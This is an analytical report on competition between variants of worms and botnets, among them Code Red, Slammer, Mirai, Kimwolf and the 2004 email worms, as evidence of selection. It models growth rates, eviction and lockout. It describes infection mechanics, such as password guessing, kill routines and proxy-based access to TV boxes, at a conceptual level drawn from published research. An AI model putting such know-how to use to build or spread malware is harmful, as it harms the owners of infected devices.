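# Competition between variants of worms and botnets as evidence of selection in self-copying software

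## How self-spreading malware can undergo selection

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another across a network. It runs on its own, whereas a computer virus in the strict sense inserts its code into other programs and runs when they do (Spafford, 1994, *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*). In 1982, John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory described the first worms, which did useful jobs such as delivering mail and reclaiming file space. The usual example of a harmful worm is the Internet Worm of November 1988, which clogged thousands of machines. Nearly all the worms in this report are malware, meaning software that works against the owner of the machine it runs on.

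A botnet is a set of infected devices that take orders from one operator, the person or group who runs the botnet and changes its code. A device here is any machine that malware can infect, such as an office PC, home router or security camera, and corresponds to a host in biology. Infected devices get their orders by contacting a control server over the internet. "Worm" refers to how the software spreads and "botnet" to what the operator does with the infected devices, so one program can be both. Bursztein's example in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* is Mirai, a malware family that began infecting cameras, video recorders and routers in August 2016.

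Malware operators often attack the same devices, and malware families come in variants that differ in their code, target list or control servers. Over months, some variants become common and others vanish. This looks much like natural selection, but whether it is depends on what selection requires and on how a variant spreads between devices.

### One infection, step by step

Mirai's author published its source code on 30 September 2016. Antonakakis, April and colleagues used it to reconstruct Mirai's infection cycle in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017).

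A device infected with Mirai sends connection requests to random internet addresses to find devices that answer on Telnet, an old remote-login service that many cheap devices leave open. When one answers, the infected device tries ten username and password pairs, drawn at random from a built-in list of 62. If a pair works, the infected device sends the address and the working password to a report server, whose address is stored in Mirai's code, but installs nothing itself.

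A loader, a server the operator uses to install malware, then logs in to the new device, identifies its processor type, and makes it download and run a copy of Mirai built for that processor. The new copy disguises its name and deletes its file, so it exists only in memory and a reboot clears it. It therefore has little persistence (the ability to survive reboots, clean-up or the loss of its control servers). It kills any competing malware it finds (eviction) and shuts down the remote-login services through which a rival could enter (lockout). It then scans random addresses for more devices while it waits for commands from the control server, typically to flood a website with traffic.

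Devices infected with Mirai search for new victims, and a loader copies the malware onto them. A classic worm sends its own code onward, but a device that Mirai infects receives whatever file the operator has put on the loader. Bursztein notes that newly reported devices get the latest version. If the operator replaces the file, every later infection is of the new version, even when a device running the old version found the victim.

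### The three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of the conditions for selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). He reduced Darwin's argument to variation (individuals differ), unequal survival and reproduction (some kinds leave more descendants than others), and inheritance (offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect survival and reproduction). Anything that meets these conditions can evolve, and Lewontin applied them to molecules, cells and whole populations as well as organisms. In this report, a replicator is anything that makes copies of itself that inherit its traits.

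Variation is easy to find in malware. Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028 Mirai samples and extracted 48 different password lists from the roughly three quarters that ran on the most common processors. The control servers fell into 33 groups with no infrastructure in common, which suggests that several operators worked independently.

Inheritance happens indirectly, through the loader. An infected device reports the vulnerable devices it finds to its variant's server, whose loader then installs the same variant with the same password list, unless the operator has changed the file in the meantime. This still meets Lewontin's condition for inheritance, which requires a correlation between parent and offspring but no particular mechanism.

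Unequal copying shows up in how often infected devices look up the names of their control servers. At one large American internet provider, the biggest of the 33 groups peaked at 61,440 lookups in a day and the fifth biggest at 9,467. The original botnet led in late September and early October 2016, but two newer groups overtook it by the middle of the month. One provider's lookups are a rough guide to size, and a difference in size is evidence of selection only if it comes from something the copies inherit. An operator who started earlier or rented a faster loader could end up with more devices while running identical code.

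A fast loader benefits every infection of a variant and the infections that follow, but that does not make it an inherited trait. In the biologist John Endler's version of the conditions for selection, the resemblance between parents and offspring must be at least partly independent of their shared environment. A fast loader is part of that environment, whereas a longer password list is part of the code. Field data seldom separate the two, which accounts for much of the difficulty in interpreting the record of malware competition.

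New variants come mostly from people editing the code, and almost none come from copying errors. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, asked whether viruses are a form of artificial life in a workshop paper, *Computer Viruses* (1991), and answered no in a 1994 article, largely for this reason. He grants that viruses have variants, some more than a dozen, but he declines to call this evolution because every change was "wrought by an outside agency: the programmer".

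This may well be right as an argument about whether viruses are alive, but it fails as an argument against selection because none of the three conditions mentions where variation comes from. Godfrey-Smith (2007) argues in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that variation need not be random and can even be aimed at being useful, and that the line between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. He concedes that selection may explain less when variation is directed, which matters for malware. If an operator adds an attack on a new kind of router and the variant spreads, selection explains the spread, but the operator's work explains why the variant had the useful new attack.

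Spafford's second objection is that the computer does the copying, and the virus is no more self-reproducing than the blueprints for a photocopier. But selection does not require things to copy themselves, as one of Lewontin's own examples shows. In test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, strands of RNA multiplied only because the experimenters supplied an enzyme that copied them, yet mutant strands that the enzyme copied faster still took over the mixture.

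### Growth rates, and three ways to gain share

A variant's growth rate, r, is the number of new infections minus losses, per infected device, per unit of time. Its reproduction number, R0, is the number of devices one infected device infects before it stops spreading the malware, when all other devices are uninfected. The selection coefficient, s, is one variant's growth rate minus another's.

A variant can gain on a rival by reaching free devices first, taking devices the rival holds, or keeping its own devices longer. A small model separates these three effects. In it, two variants can infect the same set of devices, called the device pool, and F is the fraction of the pool that is free.

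- b is the number of devices that one infected device would infect per day if the whole pool were free.
- e is the number it would take from the rival per day if the rival held the whole pool.
- d is the fraction of a variant's devices that it loses per day to reboots and clean-up.

If I₁ and I₂ are the fractions of the pool that the two variants hold, their growth rates are

r₁ = b₁F − d₁ + (e₁ − e₂)I₂

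r₂ = b₂F − d₂ − (e₁ − e₂)I₁

and subtracting the second from the first gives

s = (b₁ − b₂)F + (e₁ − e₂)(1 − F) + (d₂ − d₁)

The first term represents competition for free devices, which matters most early on, when F is close to 1. The second represents eviction and grows as the pool fills. Lockout also affects this term by pushing the rival's e towards zero. The third represents persistence, which matters at every stage. Lewontin observed that selection does not require scarcity, since the proportions of two bacterial strains in excess broth will change if one divides faster. In that case only the first term applies, and F stays at 1.

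R0 and r can rank two variants in opposite orders. Suppose variant 1 infects two devices a day and holds each for a day on average, while variant 2 infects only 0.4 a day but holds each for ten days, and neither evicts the other. Variant 2 has the higher R0 (4 against 2), but variant 1 has the higher growth rate in an empty pool (1.0 a day against 0.3), so at first it gains on variant 2 at s = 0.7. Once only a quarter of the pool is free, the same formula gives s = −0.5, and variant 1's share falls even though neither variant's code has changed. Epidemiologists distinguish the two numbers for a related reason. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics*, a paper on the coronavirus behind Covid-19, points out that counts of variants over time show only the difference in growth rates, and that inferring reproduction numbers from it requires an assumption about the time between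 one infection and the next.

### How fast a share changes

Suppose now that both growth rates stay constant. Each variant's numbers grow as e^(rt), so the ratio of variant 1 to variant 2 grows as e^(st), and the natural logarithm of that ratio rises by s every day. If p is variant 1's share of the devices that the two hold between them, the ratio is p/(1 − p), the odds, and

ln[p/(1 − p)] at time t = ln[p/(1 − p)] at the start + s·t

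The derivation applies to anything that multiplies. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* gives the same derivation for two lines of tumour cells that grow exponentially and do not interact.

A variant's log-odds are about −4.6 at a share of 1% and about +4.6 at 99%. The difference is 9.2, so the takeover lasts 9.2/s days, which is 46 days at s = 0.2 a day or a little over nine days at s = 1. The variant takes half of that time to rise from 1% to 50%. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang*, which describes tools for tracking coronavirus variants, uses the same calculation for a rise from 10% to 90%, which takes 44 days at s = 0.1.

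A variant's selection coefficient, s, depends on its environment. Lewontin reports that one mutant from the RNA experiments doubled every 2.0 minutes in the presence of an inhibitor, while the original strain took 4.1 minutes. This gives an s of about 0.18 per minute, enough for the mutant to go from 1% to 99% of a mixed population in under an hour. Without the inhibitor, both strains doubled every minute, and s was zero. Because s measures changes in relative share, not total numbers, a variant can gain share even while shrinking, if its competitor shrinks faster.

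The line stays straight only while s is constant. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* gives conditions that guarantee this, namely that selection does not depend on how crowded the population is and that the competitors do not interact. Malware tends to break both, because free devices run out and variants evict one another. If the loader can install only so many copies an hour, new infections also stop growing in proportion to the number of infected devices. Antonakakis and colleagues list a loader bottleneck among the possible reasons why Mirai at first grew more slowly than some older worms. An operator can also change s overnight by releasing a new version. The formula still gives an average s between two dates when counts exist for both, and most of the record allows nothing better, but projecting that average forward is much riskier.

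### The ecological analogy

Spafford's article, though sceptical, describes viruses in ecological terms, as species with niches set by machine type. Some are "territorial" and mark an infected system so that others of their type stay out. The DenZuk virus sought out and overwrote copies of the Brain virus, behaviour he calls predatory. He attributes all of this to the programmers.

Crandall, Ensafi and colleagues turned the comparison into a research programme in *The Ecology of Malware* (2008). The interactions they list include competition, predation, parasitism and facilitation, in which one program helps another. Predation covers what this report calls anti-worms, self-spreading programs that remove other malware or close the security hole it uses. Spafford stressed the author's role, but Crandall and colleagues stressed its limits, since an author can neither fully predict nor control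 how the code will fare among other people's malware on machines the author has never seen. These limits matter more for selection, because they leave the success of variants at least partly outside their authors' control.

They also tested for competition, using two years of data from a honeypot (a decoy machine that records attacks) at a single location. They treated the port on which an attack arrived, a number that identifies a network service, as the attacker's species. They treated each block of 65,536 internet addresses as a site, like an island in an ecological study. This gave eight species across 1,453 sites. Using a statistical method that co-author Joshua Ladau had helped devise, they checked whether species with similar needs appeared together less often than they would without competition. These species did appear together less often (p < 0.0001). A test for facilitation, in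 which species help one another, found no evidence of it.

Most of the effect was between port 135, which mainly indicated the Blaster worm, and port 445, which indicated the Sasser worm or botnets. Crandall and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that botnet operators often patched the hole Blaster used, because Blaster kept rebooting the machines, which drew attention to them. The other is that the reboots led network administrators to tighten security generally, so the two kinds of malware competed indirectly, through defenses that shut out both.

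This is decent evidence that kinds of malware interfere with each other, but weak evidence of selection between variants. A port number groups together every variant that uses that port, and the test measured which kinds occur together, not whether one replaced another. Crandall and colleagues did not settle what malware consumes, but suggested processor time, bandwidth, human attention or money. For worms and botnets that spread through the same vulnerability, the simplest candidate is the device itself, which is also the easiest to count.

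## Spreading into devices nobody else has infected

While most of the device pool is free, two variants can compete without infecting the same device. Which one gains on the other then depends almost entirely on the first term of the model above, (b₁ − b₂)F. The clearest case is from 2001, when two versions of one worm differed in a single inherited trait.

### One changed number in Code Red

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye disclosed a hole in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft released a patch eight days later, and on 12 July a worm called Code Red began to infect unpatched machines. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy tracked the worm by recording traffic to a block containing 1/256 of all internet addresses, which held hardly any real machines. Ordinary users have no reason to contact such addresses, so nearly all traffic to them comes from scanning.

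Code Red chose its targets with a pseudo-random number generator. This formula turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for a given seed. Version 1 had its seeds written into the code, so every infected machine probed the same addresses in the same order. The machines that were clearly running version 1 all probed the same 23 addresses in the monitored block. Moore and his co-authors rebuilt the generator from a disassembled copy of the worm that eEye supplied, and it produced the same 23 addresses.

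Normally each newly infected machine adds to a worm's search, so the worm spreads faster as it grows. But each machine infected with version 1 started at the top of the same list, which earlier machines had already worked through, so every target it tried was already infected or immune. Only the machine furthest down the list could reach anything new, so the worm spread about as fast as one machine can search, however many machines it had infected.

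At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July a second version appeared. According to CAIDA, the San Diego research group behind these measurements, it was identical to version 1 except for the seed, which now differed from machine to machine. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, counted 359,104 infected machines in about 13 hours. Infections grew exponentially from 11:00 to 16:30 and peaked at more than 2,000 new machines a minute. At midnight a date check in the code switched every copy from spreading to attacking a White House website.

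CAIDA judges that version 1 spread slowly but gives no total for it. A rough estimate is possible from version 2, whose infections doubled every 37 minutes, so each infected machine found a little over one new machine an hour. If version 1's front-runner found new machines at the same rate, the whole worm gained about 27 machines a day.

The two versions of Code Red provide some of the clearest field evidence of selection on code. Both exploited the same vulnerability in the same month and drew on the same pool of vulnerable machines. Code Red also sent its own code to the next machine without a loader, so every copy inherited its parent's method of choosing random seeds. Version 1's head start of a week made no difference. A person wrote the change, but version 2 then spread without further human action.

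The number of machines that version 2's author infected by hand at the start is unknown. The first three machines to probe the monitored block in July were not on version 1's list, and Moore and his co-authors believe that whoever released the worm had planted it on them. Planting version 2 on more machines would have made it peak earlier, but could not have produced five and a half hours of exponential growth. The two versions also competed for very few machines, because version 1 had infected few of the vulnerable ones. Version 2 multiplied faster, as one type does in Lewontin's broth example.

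### Scan rate, hit rate, pool size and bandwidth

For a worm that probes random addresses, b is a product of three numbers:

b = (probes per unit of time) × (pool size ÷ 4.3 billion) × (chance that a probe of a vulnerable device succeeds)

All of these worms searched IPv4, the internet's older numbering system, which has 4.3 billion addresses. If losses are small, the number of infected devices doubles every 0.69/b, where b is the rate at which each infected device infects others.

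Moore and colleagues measured about 11 probes a second from each machine running Code Red version 2. With a pool of 359,000 machines and every probe succeeding, the formula gives a doubling time of 13 minutes, about a third of the measured 37. That pool is probably too large, because the 359,000 machines were never all switched on together. Many seem to have been office computers, with more of them active from eight in the morning and fewer in the evening. During two weeks in August, when the worm was spreading again, at most 143,000 machines were active in any ten minutes. With that figure the formula gives 32 minutes, but the close agreement is partly luck, because some owners had patched their machines by then.

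Defenders can also shrink the pool of vulnerable devices. When version 2 resumed spreading on 1 August, it reached about 275,000 addresses in a day, down from 359,000 in July. Moore and colleagues attributed the difference to patching.

How fast a worm can search for new machines depends on how it makes contact. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) compares Code Red with Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer or a time-out, so most of its search threads were idle. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Early on, infected machines averaged about 4,000 copies a second, and the fastest one observed sent 26,000.

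CAIDA (2003) estimated that each copy of Slammer infected about seven machines a minute, and gave the doubling time as 8.5 seconds. But 8.5 seconds is the time one copy needed to infect one machine. New copies began searching at once, so the population would have doubled in about 6 seconds. Putting seven infections a minute and 4,000 probes a second into the formula gives a pool of about 125,000 machines, which fits the published count of at least 75,000, "perhaps considerably more".

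Slammer spread so fast that its own copies slowed it down. Within about three minutes the infected machines were sending a total of more than 55 million probes a second. Growth then fell below the exponential curve, even though many vulnerable machines were still uninfected, because network links had filled up and some networks had shut down under the load. Each new copy had to share the links with existing copies, so it added less to the search than the one before. Crandall and colleagues suggested that bandwidth was one of the resources malware might compete for, and here copies of a single worm competed with one another for it. Slammer still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, though it probably infected fewer machines in total than Code Red because fewer machines were vulnerable to it.

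Like version 1 of Code Red, Slammer had a faulty random number generator. Two programming errors confined each copy to a fraction of the address space, but this did little to limit the worm's spread, because each copy took its seed from the time since its machine had last started. Different copies therefore searched different fractions, and together they covered the whole address space.

A worm can also raise its hit rate by favouring some addresses over others. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same hole as Code Red from 4 August 2001, sent one probe in eight to a random address. It sent the others to addresses numerically close to the infected machine's own, on the theory that neighbouring machines tend to run the same software. It also ran at least three times as many search threads as Code Red. Moore and colleagues saw no increase in the number of machines probing their network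 after CodeRedII arrived. They had expected none, because CodeRedII infected the same machines that Code Red held or had held.

### How fast Mirai grew

Mirai left a better record because its connection requests could be identified. Such requests carry a sequence number that is normally random, but Mirai always set it to the address it was probing. A random number would match the address once in 4.3 billion requests. Antonakakis and colleagues monitored 4.7 million unused addresses, known as a network telescope, from July 2016 to February 2017. They expected about 86 matches by chance and found 116.2 billion.

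Those probes came from 55.4 million addresses, but Mirai never controlled nearly that many devices. Internet providers reassign home addresses, so one camera can appear under dozens of them over several months. Code Red had shown the same effect, with two million addresses over two weeks in August but no more than 143,000 active in any ten minutes. Antonakakis and colleagues therefore counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour, and dropped a device after 20 minutes of silence. The telescope covers about one address in 900, so a device sending five probes a second, the slowest they counted, hits it roughly every three minutes, and 20 minutes of silence is a fairly safe sign that the device has stopped.

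The telescope cannot separate one Mirai variant from another, which is a weakness for studying competition. The variants kept the quirk along with the rest of the code, so the telescope gives only the total for the whole family. A variant whose author had removed the quirk would not have shown up.

Mirai's start on 1 August 2016 was abrupt. A single machine at an American hosting company scanned the internet for about two hours. Some 40 minutes after it stopped, the botnet appeared:

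- 834 devices were scanning within the first minute.
- About 11,000 were infected within ten minutes.
- 64,500 were infected within 20 hours.

Antonakakis and colleagues give a doubling time of 75 minutes for this early growth, but no single rate fits all three counts. The number of infected devices rose from 834 to 11,000 in nine minutes, doubling about every two and a half minutes. It then took nearly 20 hours to reach 64,500, doubling about every eight hours. At a steady 75 minutes per doubling, 834 devices would have become 64,500 in under eight hours. The most likely explanation for the fast start is that the operator had already compiled a list of vulnerable devices during the two-hour scan, and the loader then worked through it. If so, the first counts reflect the operator's preparation and are poor evidence of how well Mirai spread from device to device.

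With that caution, the 75-minute doubling time can be compared with those of older worms. Antonakakis and colleagues cite nine minutes for Blaster, a Windows worm of 2003. The infection rates in the last column are calculated from the doubling times, except for Slammer, whose doubling time is calculated from CAIDA's estimate of its infection rate.

| Worm | Doubling time early on | New infections per infected device per hour |
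|---|---|---|
| Slammer | about 6 seconds | 420 |
| Blaster | 9 minutes | 4.6 |
| Code Red version 2 | 37 minutes | 1.1 |
| Mirai | 75 minutes | 0.55 |

Apart from the loader bottleneck, Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that Mirai ranks at the bottom partly because cameras and home routers have little bandwidth and computing power. Most of the infected devices scanned at an estimated rate below 250 bytes a second, about a six-thousandth of Slammer's 1.5 megabytes a second. The Mirai figure is an underestimate, because the malware may have paused its scanning to try passwords or carry out attack orders.

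Mirai got into devices by guessing passwords, and it often failed on devices it could have infected. If it drew ten username and password pairs at random, with equal odds, from its list of 62, it would fail on five out of six visits to a device that accepted only one pair on the list. The list also determined which devices Mirai could infect. China had 22.5% of the world's devices with Telnet open before the outbreak but only 6.5% of Mirai infections in September, while Colombia had 1.7% of the devices and 14.0% of the infections. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that the manufacturers dominating each market explain the difference.

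By September, Mirai held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, in the same range as Code Red, even though Code Red had spread twice as fast. Once a worm has had time to spread through the devices it can infect, its size depends on how many there are and how quickly it loses infected ones. Speed matters when another variant is competing for the same devices.

### When the pool fills up

Suppose variant A starts on 834 devices and doubles every 75 minutes, while variant B starts on 8 devices and doubles every 37 minutes. A's figures are those of Mirai, and B's doubling time is that of Code Red. Both can infect the same 300,000 devices, and for now neither loses any devices or takes any from the other.

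B starts with about 1% of the infected devices and gains on A at s = 0.57 an hour. If nothing slowed either variant, A would still lead after eight hours, with roughly 70,000 devices to B's 64,000. At 8.9 hours the two would fill the pool, with 118,000 devices for A and 182,000 (61%) for B.

In practice, A and B both slow down as free devices become scarce, because more of their probes land on devices that are already taken. With this slowdown included, the pool is 90% full after about eleven and a half hours and 99% full after about fourteen. The final split hardly changes, because crowding multiplies both growth rates by the same fraction, F. A and B go through the same growth as in the simple version, only more slowly.

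After that B's share stays at 61%. B is still twice as fast at finding free devices, but none are left, so the first term in the formula for s is zero. B can gain further only by evicting A, which lockout like Mirai's makes harder, or by keeping its devices longer than A does. If reboots and clean-up keep freeing a few devices, B also picks up more than its share of those.

The outcome depends on the size of the pool. With 30,000 devices instead of 300,000, B ends up with only 23%, because A has infected most of them before B gets going. With three million, B takes 86%. The larger the pool, the more growth rate matters relative to a head start. A variant's final share is therefore an unreliable guide to its growth rate. B has the same code and the same growth rate in all three pools, but someone who saw only the smallest pool after it had filled would probably conclude that A was the better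 spreader.

### A new way in opens a new pool

When existing variants have already infected the devices they can reach, an operator can add a way into others. On 26 November 2016, the telescope began to record probes from a new Mirai variant that exploited a vulnerability in the service internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. By the end of the month, the number of infected devices had jumped to a peak of 600,000, from between 200,000 and 300,000 earlier.

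The new devices were in different places from the old ones. Most of Mirai's devices had been in South America and South-East Asia, but between 25 and 27 November European providers such as Eircom and TalkTalk replaced seven of the ten most infected networks. The European providers had dropped out of the top ten again by 10 December. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers suffered an outage during the attack, patched its routers soon afterwards, and the infections faded as the devices rebooted. The wider family then shrank to about 100,000 devices by the end of February 2017. At three providers the number of infected devices fell by 80% or more, which suggests the providers stepped in.

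It is harder to tell which variants benefited from the router hole. Two of the five largest groups of control servers in the study belonged to variants that scanned for it. But the study measured the size of those groups from lookups at one American provider, which would not have included infections in Irish or British homes. The larger group had also peaked there on 21 October, five weeks before the router attacks began.

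A far larger pool of devices became reachable in 2025. Internet-wide scans cannot reach most devices in a home, because the router shows the outside a single address and hides the devices behind it. Residential proxy services provided a way around this. They sell customers the use of other people's home connections, through software on a phone or TV box that passes the customer's traffic along. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in January that Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security firm Synthient, had found that some of these services would also pass requests to other devices in the same home. Many cheap Android TV boxes accept commands from their local network without a password, because the manufacturers leave a diagnostic tool switched on.

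The operators of a botnet called Kimwolf had found this before Brundage did. Chris Formosa of the network company Lumen, quoted in CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*, describes the TV boxes as "an untapped population of bots" that no other botnet could reach. Many of the boxes leave the factory with an unwanted proxy program installed, which let Kimwolf in. In 2008, Crandall and colleagues had looked for signs of one piece of malware helping another in this way and found none.

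Kimwolf is an offshoot of Aisuru, a botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices. Aisuru had at least 700,000 devices in October 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Krebs on Security (2026), writing after police seized the infrastructure of both botnets in March, reported that somebody used Aisuru to seed Kimwolf that October. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* dates Kimwolf's activity to early August, so the seeding may have enlarged a botnet that already existed. Formosa says that some of the same criminals are behind both, but Krebs on Security concluded in January, from the work of the Chinese security firm XLab, that a different group appears to operate Aisuru.

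Kimwolf's growth is better documented. Lumen's researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), saw the number of new bots rise by 300% within a week in early October and the total reach 800,000 by the middle of the month. In early December Brundage said that Kimwolf had almost doubled in a week. By the end of the year Synthient put it above two million devices, and QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* gives 1.8 million. These are estimates of devices; Synthient saw far more Kimwolf addresses, about 12 million a week. XLab adds that people switch their TV boxes off at night and on holiday, so a count at any one time misses some of them.

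Kimwolf's growth does not follow the formula for b. Its operators rented access to the proxy services and searched through them from their own servers, and nothing in these accounts suggests that infected boxes did much of the searching. Synthient found that Kimwolf infected a vulnerable box within minutes of its joining the proxy network. New infections therefore depended on how fast the operators searched and how many boxes the proxy services offered, and hardly at all on how many boxes Kimwolf already had. This explains how it could recover so quickly after one attempt to take down its control servers, when Brundage watched it go from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days.

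Kimwolf is weak evidence about selection on code, even though it outgrew Aisuru roughly threefold within three months. If infected boxes infect no others, its R0 is zero, and the copies that an operator's server installs are not offspring of earlier copies. Kimwolf had an advantage because its operators had found a route into the devices that others had not. IPIDEA, the proxy service that Kimwolf had used most, closed the hole on 28 December 2025. Synthient published its findings on 2 January, which slowed Kimwolf further but also publicized the method. Several other botnets have since copied the method and now compete for the same TV boxes.

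## Evicting rivals and locking them out

When all the vulnerable devices are already infected, malware can gain devices by evicting a rival and keep them by locking rivals out. Researchers can confirm both abilities by reverse-engineering a sample. Counting the devices a rival lost is much harder, and few published reports include such a count.

### What happens on the device

Newly installed malware checks the programs already running on the device. It identifies rivals by their names, by text in their code or by the network ports they occupy, and ends them. It then shuts down the service it came in through so that other attackers can't use it.

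Malware can work without evicting rivals or locking them out. *Worm War*, a study of router malware by Hilt, Mercês and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, notes that several botnets could share one device without technical difficulty. It attributes eviction to operators who do not want to share a router's bandwidth. The model of growth rates above assumes that only one variant holds a device at a time, which is realistic only because so many authors write malware that evicts its rivals.

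Mirai both evicts rivals and locks them out. It ends any program using the port of Telnet or of SSH, the encrypted service that largely replaced Telnet. This stops any rival on those ports and also shuts off remote login. Mirai also looks for Qbot (an older family also known as Bashlite), a family called .anime, and other variants of Mirai. The published code targets .anime by default, and Hilt and colleagues note that anyone who edits the code can change the list.

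Qbot was an obvious target because Mirai could get into most of the same devices, as well as others that Qbot could not reach. According to Antonakakis and colleagues, Qbot guessed from six usernames and 14 passwords. Mirai's 62 username and password pairs covered most of those and added logins for routers and cameras.

Mirai was already spreading when it gained the ability to evict rivals and lock them out. Between 7 August and 30 September 2016, people uploaded 24 different Mirai samples to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files. During that period Mirai's author added code to close the Telnet ports, and a sample from 29 September aggressively killed competing malware. By then Mirai had reached 200,000 to 300,000 devices. Killing rivals can hardly explain that first rise, unless the feature was in use well before anyone uploaded a sample with it.

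The author published the code a day later, so every variant built from it started with the same ability to kill rivals. Eviction enters the formula for s as a difference, (e₁ − e₂). If two variants evict each other equally well, the difference is zero, and neither gains share through eviction, however many devices they take from each other. To gain from eviction, a variant needs something its rival lacks, such as a longer list of targets, a name missing from the rival's list, or another way into devices.

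The published data don't show how many devices Mirai took by eviction. The network telescope tracked only the Mirai family as a whole, so it could not detect devices that Qbot lost or that passed between Mirai variants. Eviction may have helped the two newer groups that overtook the original botnet in October 2016. But the larger group showed no change in its code over time, so a better kill routine probably doesn't explain its lead.

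### First arrival and last arrival

Which malware keeps a device depends on what the first arrival did and what the newcomer can do.

| | Newcomer cannot evict | Newcomer can evict |
|---|---|---|
| **First arrival leaves the way in open** | Both run on the device | The last arrival keeps it |
| **First arrival closes the way in** | The first arrival keeps it | The first arrival keeps it, unless the newcomer has another way in |

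Malware that evicts a rival without locking it out keeps the device only briefly. Suppose a rival botnet has 100,000 devices, each sending five probes a second to random addresses. Together they probe any one address about every 2.4 hours. If the rival guesses passwords as Mirai did and the device accepts only one username and password pair, each probe has about a one in six chance of getting in, so the rival takes the device after about 15 hours on average. With 300,000 rival devices, roughly the size of the whole Mirai family in September 2016, the average falls to five hours. Malware that closes the port prevents this until the device reboots and the port reopens.

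Lockout in turn makes eviction less useful. If every variant closes the same service, a newcomer that relies on it cannot get in to evict the variant already there. After a reboot the newcomer can get in, but by then there is usually no rival left to evict. Eviction is still useful against rivals that leave the service open, or for a variant that enters through a different service.

Mirai left some services open, so Antonakakis and colleagues could still identify infected devices through HTTPS, the protocol for secure websites, and FTP, a protocol for transferring files. The original Mirai looked for Telnet, but its later variants together targeted 11 more protocols. A malware author who finds a new way in also has good reason to include a kill routine, since many of the devices it reaches will already be infected. One would expect this kind of arms race, but new ways in also lead to uninfected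 devices, and the spread of protocols alone cannot show which motive mattered more.

A kill routine works only on rivals it can identify, so malware authors rename their programs, and their competitors then extend their kill lists. Trend Micro's *A Floating Battleground*, a study of malware on cloud servers, compares these lists to primitive antivirus software. A malware author who wants to keep a device has to follow what competitors release, much as an antivirus company follows new malware.

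Operators also attack each other's control servers. Mirai botnets attacked 47 of the 484 control-server addresses that Antonakakis and colleagues saw issuing attack commands. On 22 October 2016 a researcher who posted as MalwareTech reported one such attack as it happened, according to IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war, enslave Chinese firm's surveillance cameras*. Flooding a control server can cut a rival operator off from a botnet for a while, but the devices stay infected. These attacks are competition between people who use botnets as weapons, and they provide little evidence about whose code is better at holding devices.

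### How the traits spread through router malware

Hilt and colleagues trace most malware for routers and similar devices to three sets of freely available code. Kaiten, also called Tsunami, has been public since 2001, and was followed by Qbot and then Mirai. Mirai could kill rival malware from the day its code appeared, while only recent variants of Kaiten and Qbot have the feature. The three families now share this trait despite their different origins.

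Malware sellers advertise the ability to kill rival bots. One forum post offered a version of Kaiten with a "pretty good botkiller". For $150 or more, a buyer could get a private variant, a working server, a bot killer and a password guesser, although renting a plain Qbot botnet cost as little as $5 a month. Forum users also discussed Mirai's ability to protect the ports for SSH, Telnet and ordinary web pages against later infections. Malware authors can read one another's code and copy useful features from one family into another, whereas animals cannot copy a rival species' claws. Momentum, a botnet that Trend Micro described in December 2019, carried a list of 438 process names to kill, including some from Mirai.

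All of this shows that malware authors and buyers expect to benefit from eviction. It does not show how many devices Kaiten, Qbot or Mirai took from one another, because Hilt and colleagues measured only attempts to get in. Trend Micro (2020) announced the study in July 2020 and warned of a surge in attacks on routers from late 2019. Monthly attempts to guess router passwords rose from 23 million in September 2019 to 249 million in December. Hilt and colleagues think infected routers are the most likely source but cannot say how many of the attempts came from them. If attempts on each unlocked router rose in proportion, such a router would have passed between botnets about ten times as often in December as in September, and lockout would have been far more valuable.

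### Email worms in 2004

Some malware removed competitors long before Mirai. In early 2004 three worms, Netsky, Bagle and MyDoom, were spreading between Windows computers through email attachments. Their authors released new versions every few days, and antivirus companies labelled the versions with letters.

The Register's *War of the worms turns into war of words* (2004), published on 3 March, reported three new versions of Netsky designed to remove Bagle and MyDoom. Bagle's author had released nine versions since 27 February. Netsky did not disable a new version of MyDoom, version G, which The Register took to be a response to Netsky. Kramarenko (2004), in *Internet*, citing the antivirus company Sophos, reported that earlier versions of Bagle also removed traces of Netsky, so each worm may have evicted the other.

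The worm writers also hid messages to each other in their code, which researchers at the Finnish company F-Secure were among the first to find. According to eWeek's *Virus Spitfires* (2004), Bagle.J contained a complaint that Netsky was ruining the Bagle writer's business, followed by "wanna start a war?" Netsky.F contained the reply "Bagle – you are a looser!!!!" Silicon Republic's *It’s war as worm writers trade secret insults in code* (2004) reports that MyDoom.G also contained a note to Netsky's creators. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Virus Alphabet, War!, Port 3389 Spike, WinZip Issues* reproduced a message that Netsky's author signed "Skynet AntiVirus".

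Chris Belthoff of Sophos, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, said that spammers were probably behind MyDoom and Bagle, because many versions left a back door that let someone use the computer to send spam. He saw no profit motive behind Netsky and suggested that its author might be jealous of the attention the others were getting. Steven Sundermeier of the antivirus company Central Command told The Register that the apparent feud between the worm writers might be a cover-up.

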